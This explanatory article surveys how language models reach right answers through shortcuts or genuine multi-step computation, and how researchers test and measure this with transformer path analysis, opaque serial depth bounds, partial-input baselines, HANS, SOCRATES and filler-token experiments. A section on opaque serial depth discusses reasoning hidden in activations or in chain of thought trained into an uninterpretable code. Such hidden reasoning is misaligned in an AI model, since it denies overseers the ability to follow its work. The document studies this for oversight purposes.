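# Shallow shortcuts in language model answers and how to detect them

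## What makes an answer shallow

People often call a language model's right answer shallow if the model reached it by a heuristic or a shortcut. A heuristic is a rule that works on many inputs without carrying out the procedure that guarantees the result. A shortcut skips the steps that a test is meant to measure, for example by using a memorised link between question and answer. Developers usually score capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, on the final answers. They take a right answer as a sign of some ability, such as doing a sum or combining two facts, but the model may have used a heuristic or a shortcut instead.

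### One answer, two routes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model correctly continued with "Austin". A person would probably get there in two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. This is a two-hop question, which requires joining two facts through an unstated middle item. Researchers call that item, here Texas, the bridge entity.

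The model could also have reached Austin without first working out that Dallas is in Texas. Many documents mention Dallas and Austin together, and training on them could leave a direct association between the two names. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, counts such direct links from the first item to the answer as a primary form of shortcut.

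A model can name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas by first identifying the state as Texas, or by relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. A test that scores only the answer can't distinguish the two, but changing the question can reveal the difference. If Oakland replaces Dallas, a model that identifies the state should reach California and then Sacramento, while a model with only the Dallas–Austin link has no basis for an answer. A model that has also memorised an Oakland–Sacramento link will pass again, so the examiner has to find a city that training documents rarely mention alongside its state capital. The examiner can also keep the city and change the second fact. Asked for the largest city in the state containing Dallas, a model that relies on the association may still say Austin instead of Houston. How much the examiner has to vary the question depends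 on how much the model has memorised, which the examiner seldom knows.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that two models with identical inputs and outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other brittle. They conclude that nobody can tell the two apart without looking inside until something fails in use. This slightly overstates the problem, because the Oakland question tests for a shortcut without access to the model's internals. But examiners can't ask every question, and they will miss a shortcut that works on all the questions they think of. A model can also use more than one route. When Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas answer inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found the two-step route and the direct one working in parallel.

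### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a few facts about how they work are enough to make "short" and "long" precise. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. The attention block has several heads that run in parallel, each bringing information from earlier token positions to the current one. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Recall of stored facts often takes place in the MLP blocks.

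No block overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, and the running total at a token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel, since every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to the stream. For a model with two layers, the stream at the end is

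h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two attention blocks, and m₁ and m₂ are those of the two MLP blocks.

To choose the next token, the model multiplies the final stream at the last position by a matrix. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and another formula turns the logits into probabilities. Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results. The logit of "Austin" is therefore itself a sum, with one share from each block and one from the starting vector, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains. Transformers also rescale the stream as they go, so the shares add up to the logit only if one treats the rescaling as fixed for the given input, which is the usual practice.

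A model produces one token per run through its layers, then appends that token to the text and runs again. Chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, uses this loop. Once the model has written "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" is part of its input for later runs. If it has to answer immediately, it must work out Texas and use it within a single run.

### Paths and their lengths

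Every block adds to a shared stream, so information can bypass a block. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the output of any component can influence any later component, including one many layers later. A path is a route from the input to the output through a chosen sequence of attention heads and MLP blocks, and its length is the number of components it passes through.

*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) shows how to count the paths through a network. The paper studies image-recognition networks, which add up their blocks' outputs in the same way transformers do. At each block, a path can either enter the block or skip it. A simplified transformer with two layers, each with one attention block (A) and one MLP block (M), has four blocks and therefore 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths.

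| Length | Number of routes | Blocks on the route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 4 | A1; M1; A2; M2 |
| 2 | 6 | A1–M1; A1–A2; A1–M2; M1–A2; M1–M2; A2–M2 |
| 3 | 4 | A1–M1–A2; A1–M1–M2; A1–A2–M2; M1–A2–M2 |
| 4 | 1 | A1–M1–A2–M2 |

A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and the number with length k is the binomial coefficient "n choose k". Most paths therefore go through roughly half the blocks. Veit and colleagues calculated that in a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of paths go through between 19 and 35 blocks.

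Real attention blocks have many heads, which increases the number of paths but not their maximum length. If each layer has twelve heads, a path can go through one of them or skip them all, then go through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer and 676 paths through two layers. The longest path still has length 4, because the heads in a layer run at the same time. Path length therefore measures serial depth, the number of computing steps that have to happen one after another.

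The two ways of answering the Dallas question need paths of different lengths. The path of length 0 runs straight from the last token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues point out that it can only express which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". That doesn't help here because the last token is "is". A path of length 1 allows the direct association, in which an attention head picks up "Dallas" from earlier in the prompt and raises the logit of "Austin". Going through Texas takes at least two components, one to add a representation of Texas to the residual stream and a later one to turn that into Austin.

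Counting paths is easier than measuring how much each one matters. If every block were linear, one could multiply out (1 + A1)(1 + M1)(1 + A2)(1 + M2), and each of the sixteen terms would be the exact contribution of one path. Ferrando and colleagues do this for two simplified attention blocks and get four terms. But MLP blocks are not linear. M2's output for a sum of inputs differs from the sum of its outputs for each input alone, so there is no unique way to divide its output among the paths leading into it. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive an expansion for non-linear blocks by approximating later blocks by their slopes, but its higher-order terms soon become hard to interpret. They also warn against treating the paths as separate networks, since the paths share parameters.

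The numbers in the table don't measure influence either. In a 110-layer network, Veit and colleagues found that most of the training signal came through paths 10 to 34 layers deep, though the typical path was about 55 layers deep.

### Short computations and unreliable rules

So far "shallow" has meant that a computation has few serial steps. People also use the word for a heuristic that fails on some inputs. The two properties are separate, and all four combinations occur. The Dallas case makes them easy to confuse, because there the short route is also the one that fails when the city changes.

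A problem called parity shows three of them. Given a string of 0s and 1s, say whether the number of 1s is odd or even. The obvious method goes through the string symbol by symbol and flips a running answer at every 1, which takes a hundred steps for a hundred symbols. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, prove that a single transformer layer can do the same job. The attention block looks at all positions at once and in effect counts the 1s, and the MLP block maps the count to odd or even. For strings up to the length it was built for, this is exactly right every time. It is short and sound. (Liu and colleagues call it a "shortcut" all the same, because it needs so few layers, and they take care to distinguish this from the usual sense of a misleading statistical cue.)

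Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on random strings of 100 symbols in which 0 and 1 were equally likely. In the best of twenty runs, the model got more than 99% of its answers right on new strings of the same kind. Memorising strings can't explain this, since there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings and training covered at most a million. Yet accuracy fell when 1s were rarer or more common, and fell sharply on longer strings. The models had probably learned to count and then look up the answer for that count, with no reliable answer for counts that rarely came up in training. This shortcut is unreliable, but it would have got nearly full marks on a test made of strings like those used in training.

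The researchers then trained transformers to write down the running answer after each symbol, with attention weighted towards recent tokens. These models went through the string one step at a time and kept perfect accuracy both on strings with a different mix of 0s and 1s and on longer strings.

An answer can be long and still unreliable, even on a problem simpler than parity. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models that they had, for instance, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities, and then asked how many fruits they had. With little or no written reasoning, the models were almost always right. When Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model of 2025, wrote longer chains of thought, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90%. DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese model, did far worse. With five distracting statements,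 its accuracy was 70% for its shortest answers and 30% for its longest.

Long reasoning could be a symptom of errors rather than their cause, if models write more after going wrong. This may well be true of DeepSeek R1. Its accuracy fell steeply with length when the researchers sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length, but not when they set the amount of reasoning themselves. Claude Opus 4 got worse either way. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) later repeated the ranking method on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with better results on two of them and worse results on the other two. With distractors, it went with lower accuracy on all four, for every model compared. Whether or not length causes the errors, a long chain of thought doesn't guarantee a reliable method.

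### Two errors an evaluator can make

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the underlying ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails because of nerves. Most worries about shallow answers concern the first kind of case, but an evaluator can either credit an ability that is missing or overlook one that is present, even when every answer is correct.

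One error is to credit a model with a general ability it lacks. A model that had memorised an enormous table of sums would pass many arithmetic tests but still be unable to add, because it couldn't work out the sum of any pair of numbers missing from the table.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tried to measure how often this happens. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, infers the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour, and had to state their rule along with their answer. OpenAI's o3 beat the human average on correct grids, but about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the idea the puzzle was about, compared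 with about 7% for people. The comparison is rough, because people saw pictures instead of numbers and the researchers could not classify some 19% of the human rules. A stated rule may also differ from the method a model used, although the grid followed from the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

The opposite error is to dismiss a sound but unfamiliar method as a trick. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model must lack the real ability if it solves a problem differently from a person. Their counterexample is a network that adds using a general algorithm no human uses. They argue that it can add because the algorithm works for new numbers, whether or not it resembles human arithmetic. The one-layer solution to parity is a similar case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses older names for the two errors. Anthropomorphism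 is reading human abilities into a model too easily, and "anthropodenial", a word from the primatologist Frans de Waal, is refusing to see an ability because it takes an unfamiliar form.

The ConceptARC puzzles show that a rule can fit every example without being the intended one. In one puzzle, the right rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the objects by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This heuristic fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the colours that occur least often and returning the one with the second-lowest number. This also fitted the examples, and it gave the right answer. Beger and colleagues classed both rules as unintended rather than incorrect. The second rule looks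 like a coincidence that happened to hold. The score can't confirm that, but testing the rule on a grid in which the middle colour had the highest number would settle it.

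## How much a short computation can do

Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the Dallas sentence with "Austin" in a single forward pass, which is one run through the model's layers. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a forward pass uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one. This limits how many steps the model can take in sequence before it has to produce a token.

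A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work with, but it doesn't increase the number of steps the model can do in sequence in one pass. An attention head in layer 10 can read what layers 1 to 9 computed at earlier positions, but not what layer 11 computed there. Information therefore moves from earlier tokens to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones. It returns to the lower layers only through the token that the model produces at the end of the pass, which lets the next pass start from a result that took every layer to compute. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, conclude that a model has to write down some of its reasoning if a task needs a long enough series of steps. It is easy to overestimate how many sequential steps a task needs.

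### Combining steps in pairs

Some tasks that look sequential don't have to be done one step at a time. For example, five cups stand in a row, A B C D E, and each of eight moves swaps two neighbouring cups. The first four moves swap the cups in places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 4, then 4 and 5, and the last four repeat them. Each move is a permutation, a rearrangement of the row, and the task is to work out the combined effect of all eight. The obvious way is to combine the first two moves, then combine the result with the third, and so on. This takes seven steps, and each needs the result of the one before.

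But the combined effect of two consecutive moves doesn't depend on where the cups start. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 always sends the cup in place 1 to place 3 and shifts the other two one place left. Someone with enough helpers could therefore combine all the moves in pairs at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on.

| Round | Combinations made at once | Resulting moves (cups in between shift left) |
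|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | place 1 to 3; place 3 to 5; place 1 to 3; place 3 to 5 |
| 2 | 2 | place 1 to 5; place 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 1 | places 1 and 2 to 4 and 5 |

The row ends up as C D E A B, just as it would after eight separate swaps. This method also takes seven combinations, but only three rounds. For 1,024 moves, it takes ten rounds instead of 1,023 steps. It works for any associative operation, such as addition or multiplication, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result as long as the order stays the same.

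Liu and colleagues, who built the one-layer solution to parity, use the same idea to prove a much more general result about finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states, whose next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol. Parity is an automaton with two states (odd and even), and the row of cups is one with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. Each symbol is a rule that gives the next state for each current state, and two such rules combine just as two moves do. Liu and colleagues prove that, for any automaton and any input length chosen in advance, some transformer always computes the right state with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the length. The transformer's weights may depend on the length, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find them.

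Liu and colleagues also prove that automata that can be built from counters and simple memory cells need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input, provided the MLP blocks can get wider as the input gets longer. This class includes permutations of up to four cups, but not permutations of five.

A parallel method can be correct and still work only up to a certain length. Three rounds of pairing can combine up to eight moves, but nine moves need a fourth round. A model that had learned this method but had only enough layers for three rounds would get every list of up to eight moves right and fail on longer ones. An examiner who saw it fail on ten moves would be wrong to conclude that it had been guessing all along.

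### Following a chain of facts

The five-cup problem also appears in a proof about chains of linked facts, which are closer to what capability evaluations test. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) give a transformer a starting item and two chains of items, split into single links in an arbitrary order. The model has to name the last item in the chain that contains the starting item. They prove that if the model has to answer in one step, then for any fixed number of layers there is a chain length at which every transformer of that depth falls short of full accuracy by at least some constant amount.

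The proof relies on the fact that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class for circuits whose depth does not grow with the input length. If such a transformer could follow chains of any length, it could also compose any number of permutations of five items. That problem is among the hardest in NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth grows logarithmically with the input length. The theorem therefore depends on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which Ran-Milo and colleagues describe as widely believed. It also assumes that the precision of the model's numbers grows only logarithmically with the input length.

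The basic model has only attention layers, but the result also holds with MLP blocks of reasonable width, and even when the model can write a fixed number of intermediate tokens. If the number of tokens can grow with the length of the chain, a single layer is enough. The model looks up the link that starts from the current item, writes the next item, and repeats, with accuracy arbitrarily close to 100%. This single-layer result assumes unlimited precision, but with logarithmic precision the model still exceeds the ceiling on one-step answers.

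The theorem doesn't reveal how long a chain a particular model can follow. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, get actual numbers by making stronger assumptions about how information moves. In their task the model reads facts such as 1→2 and 2→3 in some order, then a starting number, and has to say where a given number of steps leads. They assume that a position can copy information in two ways: from its partner in the same fact, and from any earlier position that holds a number it already has. They also assume that the vectors are large enough to hold everything a position collects. Under these rules, the largest number of steps that a model with L attention layers can follow, S, satisfies

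2ᴸ⁻¹ − 1 ≤ S ≤ (3ᴸ⁻¹ − 1)/2

The limit is 3 or 4 steps with three layers, 7 to 13 with four layers, and 31 to 121 with six layers, depending on the order of the facts.

An example with three layers and four facts shows why. Suppose the facts are 1→2, 2→3, 3→4 and 4→5, and the last position in the prompt holds the starting number, 1. The first layer joins the two numbers in each fact. In the second layer, the last position finds 1→2 and copies the 2, while the other facts can merge with their neighbours. If 3→4 comes later in the prompt than both 2→3 and 4→5, its position can take in both and then holds 2, 3, 4 and 5. In the third layer, the last position matches on 2 and copies the 5, which is four steps from 1. But a position can't attend to later ones, so if 3→4 comes before 2→3 or 4→5, no position holds both 2 and 5 by the end of the second layer.

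Tian and colleagues tested this on trained three-layer transformers, using test facts that had not appeared in training. Accuracy was 100% on three-step problems, 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five. The drop alone is weak evidence for the theory, because training can fail to find a solution that exists. The effect of the facts' order is much stronger evidence. On four-step problems, the model got about 90% right when the third fact in the chain appeared after the second and fourth, and about 20% right otherwise. If the order is random, a third of prompts meet this condition, so the expected average is about 43%, close to the overall 46.1%. The 25.1% on five steps is also close to the 20% on four-step prompts where, according to Tian and colleagues, the model could only guess.

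The doubling with each layer doesn't depend entirely on these particular rules. Tian and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Clayton Sanford, Daniel Hsu and Matus Telgarsky, who built a transformer that follows k steps of a similar task with about log₂ k + 2 layers. They also proved that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, assuming that the model's size is limited and that a conjecture about parallel computing is true.

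A model trained on answers alone may learn a statistical cue even when it has enough layers for a sound parallel method. Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, gave small transformers five rules such as A→B and asked whether another rule followed from them. A model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks learned the task from examples that included the chain of rules before the verdict. Models trained on examples with only the verdict failed to learn the rule-following method and succeeded only where biases in the generated data revealed the answer. Maltoni and Ferrara also found that reasoning across layers required deeper models and more training than reasoning through written tokens.

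### Measuring the depth of one pass

Layers are a poor unit for comparing models, because designers can put very different amounts of computation into a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure called opaque serial depth, which doesn't depend on how the network is divided up. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. For an ordinary language model, the interpretable steps are its tokens, so the measure covers a single forward pass at the maximum input length.

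The length of a computation is defined using circuit depth, a concept from complexity theory. A network can be rewritten as a circuit of elementary operations, each of which either combines two numbers, as addition does, or applies a function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest chain of operations from input to output, and the depth of the network is that of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. The circuit's size must be polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, since otherwise a giant lookup table would make almost any computation look shallow.

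Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that does the job gives an upper bound. The calculation treats a sum in the same way as the cups. Adding n numbers takes about log₂ n rounds, because the additions can go in pairs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a non-linear function, for a depth of 2.
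- In the second, each unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the products (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds (2), for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. The same procedure produces much larger numbers for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
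|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, one layer accounts for about 170 operations, mostly the sums inside matrix multiplications and the rescaling of vectors, so the thousands of operations in the bound are not thousands of steps of reasoning. Input length has little effect on the bound. For the 1B model, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T for an input of T tokens, so doubling the input adds only 8 operations.

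Changes to a model's design can matter far more. Some experimental models feed the final vector of one pass directly into the next, without turning it into a token. This is a form of latent reasoning, which is reasoning in the activations instead of in written steps. If people can't interpret those vectors, a thousand such passes have a thousand times the opaque serial depth of one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether people can interpret an intermediate step. In September 2026, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They count a step as interpretable if it meets three conditions: the model first learned to imitate human-readable material at that step, its developers have not added new kinds of output there, and they have not trained it to use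 the tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations. A developer can check all three conditions before training begins. However, a chain of thought still counts as interpretable under this rule after further training has turned it into gibberish.

Sheffield and colleagues also change the circuit. An operation can be any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit can have at most 10²⁶ operations. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the earlier 4,490 for the same model. The new rules let one operation replace several, and the researchers also looked harder for calculations that can run at the same time. A depth figure is therefore meaningful only when compared with others that follow the same rules. For models with secret designs, Sheffield and colleagues suggest reporting depth as a multiple of the figure for a public model.

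Depth can mislead even when the same rules are used to count it for every model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because each of its 61 layers includes two repetitive rescaling procedures of 100 operations each, which add 12,200 in total. Each procedure handles only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it can do almost no reasoning, and Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition. They take the high figure for Kimi-K3, another open Chinese model, more seriously because it comes from the way the model carries information between tokens.

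All these figures are upper bounds on what a model could compute in one pass, and they don't show what it computed for a particular answer. Gemma 3 1B may have room for nearly two thousand operations in sequence, but if it has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, it can answer with a path through one attention head. Measurements inside the model are needed to find out how many layers an answer used, while suitable test questions can show what the model can do without written reasoning. A bound can rule out a general method that needs more serial steps than one pass allows. A single right answer doesn't contradict the bound, because the model may have memorised or guessed it.

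## Test questions designed to defeat shortcuts

Examiners look for questions on which a sound method and a shortcut would give different results. They can hide part of a question and see whether the model still answers correctly. They can change names, numbers or labels while keeping the logic, which should only lower the accuracy of a model that has memorised the original. Or they can remove questions that a model could answer by guessing or association.

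### Hiding part of the question

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Answering properly requires the premise, so a model that does well when given only the hypothesis must be relying on some pattern in how people wrote the hypotheses. Researchers call a model given only part of the question a partial-input baseline.

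In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. It chose the right one of three labels 70% of the time, compared with 91% when it saw both sentences. Paid online workers had written the hypotheses, and their wording contained clues to the labels. In datasets of this kind, for example, the word "not" often goes with contradictions, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) note in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*.

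Srikanth and Rudinger argued that a model may have a shortcut available and not use it, so high partial-input scores don't show, as many researchers had thought, that models trained on such data don't reason about the premise at all. They picked items that a simple model could label from surface clues and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise in which the girl walks an ox through a green field, but follows from one in which the ox carries her across the Sahara. A model that ignored the premise would give both versions the same label and get the new one wrong.

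RoBERTa, trained on full pairs, got 76% to 90% of the edited SNLI items right for five of the six label changes. For the sixth, from "neither" to "implies", it got only 42%. It often used the premise, but not reliably. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score suggests that a model might be ignoring the context but doesn't prove it. They tested one model on two related datasets, with edits written by hand. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that models trained on full inputs may still use the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

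For multiple-choice tests, the examiner can hide the question and show only the options. Suppose a model picks the soda can from a list that also contains styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. It may have picked soda because it is the only drink, or it may have inferred that the question is probably about recycling, which is sensible. *BenchMarker* (2026) separates the two cases by also having models guess the missing question, and it flags the item if they pick the right option but guess the wrong question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the written reasoning of 12 models that saw only the options and found elimination and recall of facts alongside shallow cues. This evidence is weaker if the written reasoning doesn't reflect how the models chose their answers.

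### Changing the surface or the logic

A memorised answer stops working when the question changes. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) compared results on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students. People scored higher on the 2025 contest than on the 2024 one, but models scored lower, possibly because they had seen more of the 2024 problems during training.

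Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, used a different sign of memorisation. A model that works problems out should do worse on harder ones, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of past contest problems right without writing any reasoning, and did no worse on the hard problems than on the easy ones. Greenblatt put together 907 less familiar problems instead, and accuracy on these did fall with difficulty.

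Changing the surface details of a question is a good way to catch memorised answers, but a heuristic can survive such changes. One heuristic for natural language inference is that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. This rule gives the same answer when an actor and a judge are replaced with a doctor and a lawyer. Detecting it requires questions in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it.

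McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS on this principle. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not. A model following the word-overlap rule would accept both implications. HANS also targets two narrower rules. Under one of them, any complete clause in the premise must be true, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept. The researchers generated 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, and the rules give the wrong answer for half of them.

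Four models, including Google's BERT, were tested on HANS after doing well on an ordinary test. They were almost always right when shortcuts such as the word-overlap rule gave the correct answer, but most of their scores were below 10% when the shortcuts failed. HANS has only two possible answers, so a model that was guessing would have been right about half the time. Scores near zero are therefore much stronger evidence of a particular heuristic than mediocre scores would have been. The training data also encouraged the word-overlap rule, with 2,158 examples that supported it and only 261 that contradicted it.

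### Removing the questions a model could guess

Two-hop questions about real facts are harder to protect from shortcuts, because the examiner seldom knows which facts appeared together in training. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called SOCRATES to address this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model could answer correctly without working out the year, either because many documents mention Johansson and the United States together or because the United States is a good guess for any question about a country.

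Yang and colleagues started with kinds of facts that people rarely combine, such as a person's birth year and that year's winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature. They dropped questions that give away the bridge, as the name "University of Washington" gives away the United States, and questions whose answer fits another well-known fact about the starting item. The second rule would exclude their own example, since Johansson was born in the United States. About 100,000 questions remained. They then searched 4.8 billion documents from six public collections of training text and discarded every question whose starting item and answer appeared in the same document under any of their names, which left 7,232 questions.

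The researchers also filtered questions separately for each model. They removed the starting item, so that the question referred only to "the year the person was born", and excluded the question from a model's score if the model still gave the right answer. They also excluded cases in which the model wrote the bridge before answering. The final score, which they call latent composability, is the share of two-hop questions a model gets right among those for which it also gets both single facts right.

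| Model | All questions | Bridge is a country | Bridge is a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 82.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 84.5% | 5.7% |

The overall scores are low mainly because 6,975 of the 7,232 questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it got 92.8% of all questions right, so it was able to combine the facts. The filters also lowered the scores, since the models' average composability was about three times as high on a similar dataset without them.

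Yang and colleagues speculate that countries are so much easier than years because models come across facts about countries together, or already combined, more often in training. They also ran an experiment on Mistral 7B, a small open model. They copied its activations at the end of a phrase such as "the year Scarlett Johansson was born" into another prompt, and checked whether the model then named the bridge. It did so more often for countries than for years, which suggests that years are harder partly because of the first hop. However, the country result comes from a narrow set of questions. Of the 166 questions, 101 ask for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and a university's name often hints at its country.

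Developers keep most training data secret, so the document search can't guarantee that a model never saw a starting item and its answer together. The high scores for countries held up when Yang and colleagues checked for such pairs with Google Search. They got firmer evidence from OLMo 7B, an open model whose training text is public. OLMo knew both facts in 110 suitable cases and combined them correctly in 13, although the starting item and answer had never appeared together in its training. In 12 of the 13, it learned the single facts before it could answer the combined question. (Teaching a model invented facts gives the examiner similar control, but it may also change how the model recalls them.)

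### Newer models and filler tokens

A later test by Greenblatt has questions whose bridge is a number, much like the years in SOCRATES. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The model has to recall that the atomic number is 37 and then that Roger Martin du Gard won in 1937. Few documents can have linked him with rubidium. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

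| Model | Two-hop questions | Three-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the SOCRATES results, which include only questions whose individual facts the model knows. But all three models faced the same kinds of question, and the rise from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro is too large for guessing to explain. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns off its reasoning, so Greenblatt used prompts that discouraged it and marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. There is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

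The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depended on filler tokens, which are meaningless text between the question and the answer. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that using the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-hop accuracy from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt had already found a smaller effect in mathematics, where the same filler raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the 907 contest problems from 45% to 51%. Random Latin text also worked, as did repeating the problem five times. GPT-4.1 and some smaller models gained little or nothing.

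Filler text, like anything that lengthens a prompt, gives the model's layers more positions to process in parallel but adds no serial steps. A test that forbids written reasoning and includes no filler may therefore underestimate what the model can do in a single pass.

Greenblatt also measured the benefit of repeating a problem as a change in the model's time horizon. This is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. With each problem repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those that would take a typical AIME participant three to four minutes. Repeats lengthened the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models that could use them. The times are rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated them. They also don't convert into serial depth, because a model may do in parallel what a person does in sequence.

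Brauer and colleagues studied what happens at filler positions in two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One of their tasks is a chain of equations with random numbers, so the models cannot answer it from a memorised fact. Adding a row of dots as filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Another task is to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

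The researchers read the dots with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens score highest there. In the two-fact task, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not. The researchers then gave another language model the 50 strongest tokens from each example, without the question, and it recovered the hidden values in 82 to 94% of the correctly answered examples.

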